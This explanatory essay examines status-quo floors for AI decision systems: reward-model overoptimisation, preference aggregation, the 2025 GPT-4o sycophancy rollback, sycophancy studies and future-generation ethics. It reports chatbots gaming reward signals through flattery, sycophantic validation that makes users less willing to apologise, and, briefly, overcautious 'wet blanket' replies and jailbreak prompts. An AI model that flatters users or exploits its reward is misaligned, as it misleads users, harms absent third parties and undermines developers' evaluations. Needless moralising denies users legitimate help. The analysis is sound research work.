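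### Staying close to a reference policy

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original system, called the reference policy. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the goal as

expected reward − λ · KL(new policy, reference policy).

The penalty is meant to keep the system among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like stopping training early. It limited how far the system moved without measurably improving the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

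Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A system that produces answers with such errors once in 100,000 raises its average score by at least 10 points, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00015 nats. Choosing the better of two answers produces over a thousand times more divergence. The score can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and the answers get no better on average.

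If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, this can't happen. Under the same conditions, optimisation with a weaker penalty can produce arbitrarily high true value if true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests to them that the errors are probably light-tailed too. But they doubt that the errors are independent of true value, and expect that future reward sources may have heavy tails.

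Heavy-tailed errors also make margins ineffective. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that accepts any option whose score exceeds a threshold, which they suggest could model a satisficer choosing at random among acceptable actions. If the errors are independent and have much heavier tails than the true values, raising the threshold eventually makes the accepted options no better than average, which for party B is a loss of 1.

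A small change to the floor calculation has much the same effect without infinite tails. Suppose one plan in 100 has a feature that makes B's model return +10, whatever the plan really does to B. The other 99 have normal errors as before. This table gives the share of accepted plans that leave B worse off:

| Reading required | Normal errors only | One plan in 100 always reads +10 |
|---|---|---|
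| 0 | 55% | 56% |
| +1 | 34% | 40% |
| +3.3 | 3% | 76% |

A moderate margin still helps, but a large one does harm because it removes nearly all the plans that the model evaluates correctly and keeps every plan that it gets badly wrong. Fewer harmful plans pass in total, but that helps little if the controller picks one of them.

Gans's Proposition 6 describes how optimisation amplifies a spurious feature of this kind. The reward is a mixture, αq + (1 − α)s, where q is an answer's true acceptability and s is a feature that the model rewards by mistake. Flattery can play this part in a deployed chatbot. RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by

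e^((αq + (1 − α)s)/λ)

and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. As the penalty weight λ falls, even a small difference in reward becomes a huge difference in probability, and the system concentrates on the highest-scoring answer, whether q or s is responsible for the score.

Gans gives an example with three possible answers and α = 0.6:

| Original probability | True acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward |
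|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, average acceptability is 0.743, and reward and acceptability are positively correlated, so the reward model looks useful. As optimisation gets stronger (smaller λ), average acceptability first rises to about 0.86, at λ ≈ 0.035, so a test under mild optimisation would show a clear improvement. Average acceptability then falls, dropping below its starting value when λ is less than about 0.008. With very strong optimisation, the system almost always gives the rare third answer, and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

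### Disagreement inside a seated group

So far the preference model has represented a party with a single true utility. But a party such as "the farms" contains people who want different things, and the floor applies to one score for all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on everyone's comparisons leads the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need it.

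Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given enough data on randomly chosen pairs, a pooled reward model ranks options by their **Borda count**, the average share of comparisons each option wins against the others. This count reflects how many people prefer one option to another, but not how strongly they prefer it.

Suppose a plan gives 60% of the farms 1 point each and takes 5 points from each of the rest. The average farm loses 1.4 points. If people compare only the plan and the status quo, the plan wins 60% of the time, so the pooled model scores it above the status quo and it passes the farms' floor.

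The verdict can also depend on options that nobody wants. If we add a third option that every farm considers worse than the status quo, the farms that gain from the plan rank it first and the third option last, while the farms that lose rank the status quo first and the plan last. The plan still wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival. The status quo now wins 40% against the plan and 100% against the third option, for an average of 70%, so the plan fails the floor even though nobody's opinion of the plan or the status quo has changed. Some people can also gain by misreporting their preferences, because the ranking depends on how they answer.

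Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range can indicate that people disagree. In a dataset that mixed judgments about helpfulness with judgments about harmlessness, their method detected the conflict without labels for the two kinds of judgment. Preferring options with less uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards). A floor could require the low end of the farms' range to stay above the status quo. But the range doesn't identify which farms lose or by how much.

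If the designer knows the subgroups, each can have its own reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a language model to maximise the score of whichever group currently scores lowest. This helps the worst-off group but can leave others below the status quo. Suppose the status quo is worth 2 to small farms and 8 to large ones. A plan worth 4 to small farms and 5 to large ones raises the lowest score from 2 to 4, so this method ranks it above the status quo, even though large farms lose 3 points. A status-quo floor for each group would rule out this plan.

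More recent work studies how much average welfare is lost when people with different preferences share one reward model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe such a model as the utility function of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's choices. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

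Their bounds depend on β, which here measures how reliably people choose the option they prefer when utilities run from 0 to 1. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 on some population. With β = 5, the exact bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average utility. The bound gets worse as choices become more reliable. When choices are noisy, people choose their preferred option more often the more strongly they prefer it, so choice frequencies carry some information about the strength of preferences. That information disappears if people always choose the option they prefer.

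RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, even without a limit on KL divergence. With such a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in β, and may be unbounded if the two options in each comparison are chosen in a correlated way. Nash learning from human feedback, which achieves the best possible bound, looks for a policy that no alternative would beat on average in comparisons. It is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the work linking such methods to voting theory is still at the preprint stage.

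Average welfare can be high while a minority does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) therefore extends the best possible bound on distortion to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Small groups need much more data. Getting the same guarantee on the comparisons for a group with 1% of the population takes a sample about 100 times as large as getting it for the whole population.

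The method still doesn't give anyone a status-quo floor. It compares a group's average utility with the best that a single policy could give that group, and a fixed share of that best can be less than the group has today. The method also requires a list of who belongs to which group, and a group missing from the list has no guarantee of its own.

Much of its advantage comes from giving different people different answers. In an example from the paper, half the users value only one response and half value only the other. A chatbot that can identify each user's group can give everyone the response they value, but a single policy for all users achieves at most half of that on average. The farms on a shared canal are in a harder position because they all have to live with the same plan.

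## Agreeable chatbots: satisfied users and unscored harm

Some chatbots learn partly from their users' approval, and users sometimes approve of flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with, flattered or validated people more than was warranted. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

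### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

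As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the frank answer earns 0.7 − 0.2w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.3w. Training then favours the flattering answer once w exceeds 0.4, even though the primary signal scores the frank one higher.

Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, as well as chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version, judging by their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly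 flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its deployment evaluations measured it. The company weighed a few experts' impressions against the users' apparent approval and decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

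OpenAI had measured users' short-term approval, but not what they would think of the answers later, whether the advice was good for them, or what happened to the people they asked about. The update's faults included fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, which can easily hurt other people. OpenAI did have safety evaluations that could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, which doesn't describe someone who is angry with a sister and wants advice.

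OpenAI then added evaluations of sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to experts' hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give feedback.

### What a floor would have done

A floor on user satisfaction would probably have let the update through, since people in the A/B test seemed to like it. Like the single score for all the farms in the valley, the test's aggregate figures could hide serious harm to a few users, such as people in a mental health crisis.

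A floor on users' later judgement would probably have stopped the update, if OpenAI could have measured that judgement in time. After two days of general use, feedback helped persuade the company to roll back the update. But that feedback isn't clear evidence that people changed their minds, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, far more than took part in the test, and many of those who complained may have disliked the new version from the start.

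Removing the thumbs-up signal would not have made the chatbot frank, because sycophancy has other sources. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of their training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and then from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models learned from stored pairs of answers, not from the ratings of a live product, so the study doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation. But it suggests that the status quo used as a floor will usually be a chatbot that is already sycophantic.

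### The other person in the quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how agreeable answers affect people's disputes. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, human respondents endorsed the conduct 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the user to be in the wrong. These rates exclude answers that took no clear side, which made up more than two-thirds of a typical model's answers to the advice questions.

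The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person the crowd had judged to be in the wrong in a dilemma adapted from the forum. They read an AI-generated reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the crowd. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-turn live chat.

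| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, willingness to repair was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale among participants who got sycophantic answers than among those who got disapproving ones. This measure covered apologising, taking steps to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group. The tone and labelling of the answers did not significantly change these effects.

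Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to return to it. The sycophancy that raised the user's score also made the user less likely to apologise to the other person in the quarrel, who took no part in the conversation and had no preference model. In the river valley, the damage to the country downstream was a by-product of giving the farms more water. Here the link is closer, because being told that you were right both pleases you and makes you less inclined to apologise.

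The experiments provide only limited evidence of harm to the other person. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, but did not follow the quarrels or interview the other side. In the live study, nobody established who was at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title that they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts, so some participants may have owed no apology.

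There was also no neutral condition, so disapproval may account for part of the gap. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking a side. In an additional study with 1,099 people, talking with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking with the neutral one did. This weakens the case that affirmation itself causes the harm. But blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, and Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral answers as approval. If participants did so here too, both chatbots could have had the same bad effect.

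People might also behave worse with no chatbot at all. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks that economists commonly study. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided alone. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted that the gap would widen. A chatbot told to be more sycophantic left the gap about the same as with no chatbot.

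This is probably because people learned from the advice and discounted the flattery. These results are reassuring about users' judgement, but less so about the effects on other people. One of the tasks was a dictator game, in which a participant decides how much money to give to somebody else. If a chatbot brings selfish and generous players closer together, the selfish players give more and the generous ones give less, so the recipients as a group may gain nothing. People who are angry with a friend may also be less likely to discount flattery than people dividing money in an experiment.

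### A floor on what users say, and on what they would say later

A satisfaction floor can let sycophancy in and then make it hard to remove. Suppose a developer applies one to advice about quarrels. The floor allows the developer to replace a frank chatbot with an agreeable one, because users rate agreeable answers more highly. If the developer then wants to make the agreeable chatbot franker, ratings are likely to fall and the floor blocks the improvement.

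A floor on user ratings would catch the most extreme flattery. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people replies to conflicts, ranging from critical to gushing. As validation increased, trust in the AI and belief in its competence first rose and then fell. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that participants considered the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already sycophantic. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Users seem to want some sycophancy but not an unlimited amount, so a floor on their ratings would not protect them from the amount they like.

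A floor on later judgement works better, but the result depends on what the developer asks. In the main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either had no AI or discussed personal matters with one of the three chatbots every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and they increasingly felt that the chatbot understood them. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. That difference is small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. After three weeks, a developer would therefore have found no problem by asking users about the chatbot again, but a slight one by asking about their friends and families.

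Users' considered judgement is what they would think if they knew how the advice had affected their lives and had time to reflect, so finding it takes more than asking them later. Many people who lost a friend because a chatbot told them not to apologise would presumably wish it had been franker, and a floor on their considered judgement would then block the agreeable answer. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this, because they questioned participants straight after the reply or the chat.

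### Why better elicitation doesn't reach the other person

One response is that the developers asked the wrong question. OpenAI promised to revise how it collects feedback and to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". A developer could also ask people months later whether they regret following the advice, or explain the difference between a frank answer and a flattering one and then let them compare the two. These changes address the users' part of the problem well, because users are already counted as stakeholders and a better measurement can detect the regret that the first one missed.

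It helps the other person only as far as the user cares about that person. Suppose not apologising is worth g to the user, even after reflection, and costs the other person h. If the user gives the other person's loss a weight of c, the user's considered gain is

g − c·h.

With g = 1 and h = 3, the floor blocks the agreeable answer only if c is greater than 1/3. Better elicitation gives the developer more accurate values of g and c, but it doesn't make c larger. If a user ends a friendship and never misses the friend, their considered judgement passes the floor, and the developer may have modelled that judgement perfectly. The user may also never find out what the other person lost, and then even sincere concern won't show up in a later survey.

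Counting the other person as a stakeholder doesn't solve the problem if both people are scored only on their satisfaction with their own chats. The benchmark *ELEPHANT* includes pairs of posts that describe one moral conflict from opposite sides, and models tend to affirm whichever side the user takes. Suppose two friends fall out and each consults the same chatbot. Both are stakeholders, and both like being told they were right, so each friend's satisfaction stays above the floor and neither apologises. To protect them, each friend's preference model would have to score the effects of the other's conversation, even if the friend never learns that it took place.

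Outside judges are a more practical safeguard. The Reddit community that assessed the 2,000 posts had no stake in pleasing the people who wrote them. A developer can require that a chatbot rarely endorse conduct that such judges condemn, without measuring anyone's satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require such behavioural audits before a model is deployed. The judges then act as proxies for the absent person, but forum users and American crowdworkers may not agree with people elsewhere about who owes whom an apology. They also hear only one side of the story, as the chatbot does.

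### Sycophancy in 2026

Leading models are still sycophantic by some measures. Besides their experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. These included the models behind the main chatbots of September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and they found no significant trend since 2024. The messages were about economic decisions, so the results show little about how the models handle quarrels.

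Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in 37,657 real conversations in which people wanted guidance from its chatbot Claude. Relationships were the subject of 12% of these conversations. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison 2026). Relationship advice is the most likely to affect an absent person, so the overall rate understates the problem for third parties.

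These figures aren't comparable with those of Conlon and Schwardmann, who counted arguments. Anthropic's classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. None of these criteria directly measures whether the answer was fair to someone outside the conversation. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. A Gemini model was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects, and the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*.

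Developers can reduce sycophancy by measuring it and training against it. Anthropic used its findings in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. When it then had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, it found significantly less sycophancy, including in replies about relationships. In June 2026, the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, described a marked improvement over Sonnet 4.6 but also slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A satisfaction floor would be more useful against this fault than against sycophancy, because the person harmed by a needlessly harsh answer is usually the one who rates it.

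## Future people whose existence depends on the plan

After a quarrel, a developer could ask the absent friend how the chatbot's advice had hurt them, but nobody can survey people who will be born 200 years from now. A designer can still guess a good deal about them, such as their need for drinkable water, and include that in a preference model. The harder problem is that a plan can change who is born, and someone who exists only because of the plan has no status-quo score.

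### Parfit's depletion case

Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Parfit (1982) discussed it in *Future generations* in connection with policies that use up natural resources. It arises because every person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, a different child would almost certainly have been born. Large policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed under a different policy.

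The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's example of a community that can either conserve or deplete certain resources. Depletion would make the quality of life slightly higher for the next two centuries and much lower after that. But different people would be born if the community conserved, so those who live later under depletion would otherwise never have existed. As long as their lives are worth living, depletion is not worse for any of them. Parfit still thought that such a large fall in the quality of life must give the community some moral reason to conserve. If he was right, it can't be true that "what is bad must be bad for someone".

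A status-quo floor expresses that principle as an inequality. Suppose that under the status quo, 1,000 people will live in the river valley in 200 years, with lives worth 8 points each. Plan B drains the aquifer and leads to 1,000 different people with lives worth 3 points each. The inequality includes u_i(s), person i's utility under the status quo, which has no value for someone born only under plan B. The controller therefore has nothing to check for these people and can truthfully report that no one is worse off. This would be true even if it modelled all 1,000 people's preferences perfectly.

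A programmer might fill the gap by scoring non-existence as 0. If the floor then covers everyone who will exist under the plan, plan B passes despite the depletion, because 3 is more than 0. If it also covers everyone who would have existed under the status quo, plan B fails, because those people fall from 8 to 0. But so does nearly every other plan, because almost any plan changes who is born. Even a plan that gives 1,000 different people lives worth 10 would fail.

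The encyclopedia describes a more promising approach, which judges each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be born. If a million possible people are equally likely to be among the 1,000 who will live in the valley, each has an expected score of 0.008 under the status quo and 0.003 under plan B, so the floor now rejects plan B. But if plan B led to 4,000 people with lives worth 3, each possible person's expected score would be 0.012, and the plan would pass. The expected score is the valley's total welfare divided by a million, so this method amounts to a floor on the total. Its defenders apply it to only some non-identity cases.

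A few philosophers accept the conclusion that choices like depletion are not wrong, so on their view a floor needs no change here. Most others reject the principle or look for a way to keep it without permitting depletion.

### A floor for whoever is born

One repair compares generations instead of individuals. The floor then requires the people of 2226, whoever they are, to do at least as well as the people who would have lived in 2226 under the status quo. This catches plan B when both populations have 1,000 people. When their sizes differ, the designer has to decide what "at least as well" means:

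| People in the valley in 200 years | Floor on total welfare (8,000) | Floor on average welfare (8) | Floor on the worst-off life (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with lives worth 3 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 4,000 with lives worth 3 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 1,000 with lives worth 8 and 500 with lives worth 6 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 800 with lives worth 9 | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Some utilitarians defend using total welfare, but a floor on the total lets the controller make up for poorer lives by adding more of them. In the extreme case, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all live well. Floors on the average and on the worst-off life avoid this, but they rule out the third plan even though the extra 500 people have good lives and the other 1,000 do as well as before. Some philosophers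 reply that the repugnant conclusion is acceptable, or that almost every credible theory implies some version of it.

In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) proposed considering both the total benefit and how much each person benefits. Under his Wide Dual Principle, a choice can be wrong even if it is worse for no one, and large benefits to individuals count for more than tiny benefits spread over a vast population. This would help rank the plans in the table, but a designer would still have to decide how much weight to give total and individual benefits and where to set the floor.

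Other philosophers argue that a choice can harm people without making them worse off than they would have been. A designer who agrees could set an absolute standard, such as safe drinking water for everyone born in the valley. The standard needs no baseline, so it applies regardless of who would have existed otherwise. But a standard worth 3 points would let lives decline from 8 to 3. And since some people in any large population will fall below almost any standard, the rule has to limit how many do, or how likely each person is to do so.

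Dalrymple's sample rule against harm compares what happens when the AI acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The rule is less clear about people who would not have been born in that case. Taken literally, it might count every injury the AI causes them, since someone who is never born is never injured. If it covers only people who would have existed anyway, it counts none of those injuries.

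### A floor on what people inherit

The controller can avoid comparing people by protecting what they will inherit. For example, it can protect an aquifer's water level regardless of who is born above it. In 1987, the World Commission on Environment and Development popularized a similar idea, sustainable development, which means meeting present needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet theirs. Wales has since written this principle into law. Davidad's suggestion that everyone should keep the resources needed for their previous standard of living could also cover later generations, if the specification included them.

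A strict floor on the aquifer would reject plan B, which uses 8 units of groundwater, but also plan A, which uses 1. The farms and the city could make plan A acceptable by spending part of their gains on putting that unit back. The controller could also replace the lost water with something else, such as a desalination plant. To decide whether the plant is a fair replacement, somebody has to estimate how useful it will be to people in 200 years, which brings back the guesswork of a preference model.

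The designer also has to list the resources. A floor on groundwater won't protect the soil, and a floor on both won't protect a language or a body of knowledge. Population matters too, since the same aquifer provides a quarter as much water per person if there are four times as many people. These problems are familiar from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work on omitted attributes. Even an incomplete list would still stop the kind of depletion that a floor on individual welfare permits.

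### Counting the concern people already have

The third repair doesn't count future people as stakeholders, but it does count present people's concern for them. This concern can be for whoever lives in the valley later, so it doesn't depend on who those people are. Suppose plan A leaves later lives unchanged, while plan B lowers them by 5 points. If the farms and the city each give that loss a weight of k, plan B is worth 5 − 5k to the farms and 4 − 5k to the city. The city's floor blocks plan B only once k exceeds 0.8. The Nash product is higher for plan A once k exceeds about 0.29, so a controller that maximises it responds to much weaker concern than the floor does.

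This approach doesn't require anyone to accept a theory of population ethics, and it gives future people no more weight than present people would choose to give them. Its main drawback is that a generation indifferent to its descendants can therefore use up everything without violating the floor. The result also depends on how people make decisions, since a group can ruin a resource that most of its members want to preserve.

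### The shared pool

In *Cooperating with the future* (*Nature*, 2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this with successive groups, or generations, of five people. Each generation had a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next generation if they took 50 or less in total; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another.

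When people decided individually, 68% took a fair share of 10 units or fewer, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four still had a pool. Two pools remained for the third generation and none for the fourth.

The researchers started another 20 pools in which each person proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 survived until their games ended. Voting let three restrained people overrule two greedy ones, and it gave people who feared that others would empty the pool less reason to do the same. The share of people choosing 10 or less rose to 88%.

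The first change made a large difference. If each person has a 68% chance of showing restraint, all five do so about 15% of the time, but at least three do so about 81% of the time. If each person's chance is 88%, at least three show restraint almost 99% of the time.

Voting worked nearly as well when another generation was less likely. Lowering the likelihood of another generation by 10 percentage points reduced a pool's chance of survival by 4.6 points. Lowering the refill threshold from 50 to 40 units, which required people to give up more, had a larger effect, reducing survival by 14.6 points.

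In a third version, a vote bound only three of the five people, and the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues then simulated 15 generations by sampling at random from the decisions people had made. With partial voting, 1.5% of pools survived, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone.

These results support counting present people's concern for later groups, because nobody in the experiment spoke for those groups. But a status-quo floor might have prevented the vote. Somebody who would take 20 units without a vote gets only 10 with one, which is below a floor set at what they would get by choosing individually. If each member has such a floor, one greedy person can block the rule that would have saved the pool.

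### A person who speaks for the future

In a 2014 experiment, researchers at Kochi University of Technology in Japan tried giving later generations a voice. Each generation consisted of three students, who discussed two options for up to ten minutes. Option A gave the first generation 3,600 yen to share and lowered both amounts on offer to the next generation by 900 yen. Option B gave the first generation 2,700 yen and left the next generation's amounts unchanged. The researchers used results from 180 students, in 12 chains of five generations. Each generation could see the earlier choices in its chain.

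In seven of the chains, one student in each group was told to negotiate on behalf of the groups that followed. This "imaginary future generation" had no extra vote or veto and was paid from the same sum as everyone else. Groups with such a member chose the sustainable option 21 times out of 35 (60%), compared with 7 times out of 25 (28%) for groups without one.

The other members' opinions also shifted, with 54% favouring the sustainable option just before the decision, compared with 28% of people in groups without a representative. In those groups, the choice depended heavily on how many members were prosocial, meaning that they tended to care about other people's payoffs in a separate test. With a representative, groups with few prosocial members chose the sustainable option about as often as groups in which everyone was prosocial.

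The difference is large, but the evidence is weaker than 60 independent decisions would provide. Groups in the same chain saw one another's choices, and there were only 12 chains. The representatives were also unreliable. Of the 33 whose final opinion the researchers could record, ten favoured the option that took money from the people they represented.

The method became part of a research programme called Future Design. Saijo (2018), in *Future Design*, presents the imaginary future generation as one of the social systems that could help people today leave behind a sustainable society. Later researchers report that, in field experiments and real policy discussions, groups speaking for the future made less short-sighted decisions and proposed more innovative plans. Much of this work comes from people who helped develop the method, and proposing a more innovative plan is weaker evidence than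 making a measured sacrifice.

Neither the pool game nor the Kochi experiment tests the non-identity problem. The later players would have existed whatever the earlier groups chose, so every bad choice left somebody worse off. The experiments show that people can learn to consider their successors, but they don't test whether people would still do so after hearing Parfit's argument that depletion harms nobody.

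### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

Wales has had a permanent representative of this kind since 2016. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* created a commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint after consulting a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) lists 55 public bodies that must work towards the Act's seven well-being goals. The commissioner, Derek Walker, monitors and advises them.

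The report opens with a message from Ameerah, an imagined ten-year-old in 2050, who thanks today's public bodies with the words "you made life better for me". Parfit's argument casts doubt on that claim, because if the public bodies had chosen differently, Ameerah would probably not exist, and some other child would have a harder life. The Act avoids this difficulty because it protects future generations' ability to meet their needs, whoever those people turn out to be.

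The commissioner's strongest power is a review under section 20, which examines how well a public body is safeguarding that ability. During a review, the commissioner can require the body to provide information unless another law forbids it. The body must then take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or it decides on an alternative (section 22). The commissioner can therefore make a public body explain its decisions but can't stop a road, a power station or a budget cut.

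The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future* (2026) assessed the Act after ten years and found mixed results. The Auditor General for Wales had concluded that the Act was changing conversations and influencing longer-term planning, but was not driving the intended system-wide change. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals. Supporters could point to better working practices, but several witnesses said it was hard to prove that the Act had caused any particular decision.

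Climate Cymru, a campaign group, told the committee that public bodies often treated the Act as a box-ticking exercise. Others noted that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Caer Smyth, a legal academic, thought courts might enforce some of its duties. But those duties mostly concern how a body makes decisions, so a body could follow the right procedure and still deplete a resource.

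By March 2026, commissioners had used section 20 only twice, both times under Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe. Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to produce action. But reviews are expensive and the commissioner relies on ministers to fund them, so the government can limit scrutiny of its own decisions without changing the law. The committee recommended that the Senedd eventually take over appointing and funding the commissioner.

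Walker has since begun a third review. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) reported in July that the review would examine energy policy, including how to move quickly to renewable energy in ways that benefit communities more. It is too early to judge the review's effect.

Two disputes in late 2026 illustrate the limits of the post. In 2019, the Welsh Government cancelled a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport on cost and environmental grounds. Because cost was one of the reasons, the cancellation is weak evidence that the Act worked. On 6 October 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026) reported that Walker had urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards". Later that day, ministers announced an 18-month study of road improvements to reduce congestion near Newport, as *Third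 Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study* (Nation.Cymru, 2026) describes. They had ruled out the old route, but according to *Campaigners condemn Labour's U-turn over M4 relief road* (Mansfield, 2026), Welsh Labour, whose government had cancelled the road, now supported building one again.

In November, Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centres until Wales had national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A countryside charity backed the call in early December (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). Walker has no power to impose a pause.

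### Would a veto help?

If the valley gave a representative of future people a veto over the controller's plans, the representative could reject plan B simply because later lives would be much poorer, which a floor on individual scores can't do. The representative could also object to a harm that nobody had put in a preference model, and might persuade the farms and the city to care more about future people, as the representatives in Kochi did with the rest of their groups. Any party that can't speak for itself would benefit from a representative in these ways, even if its identity is not in doubt.

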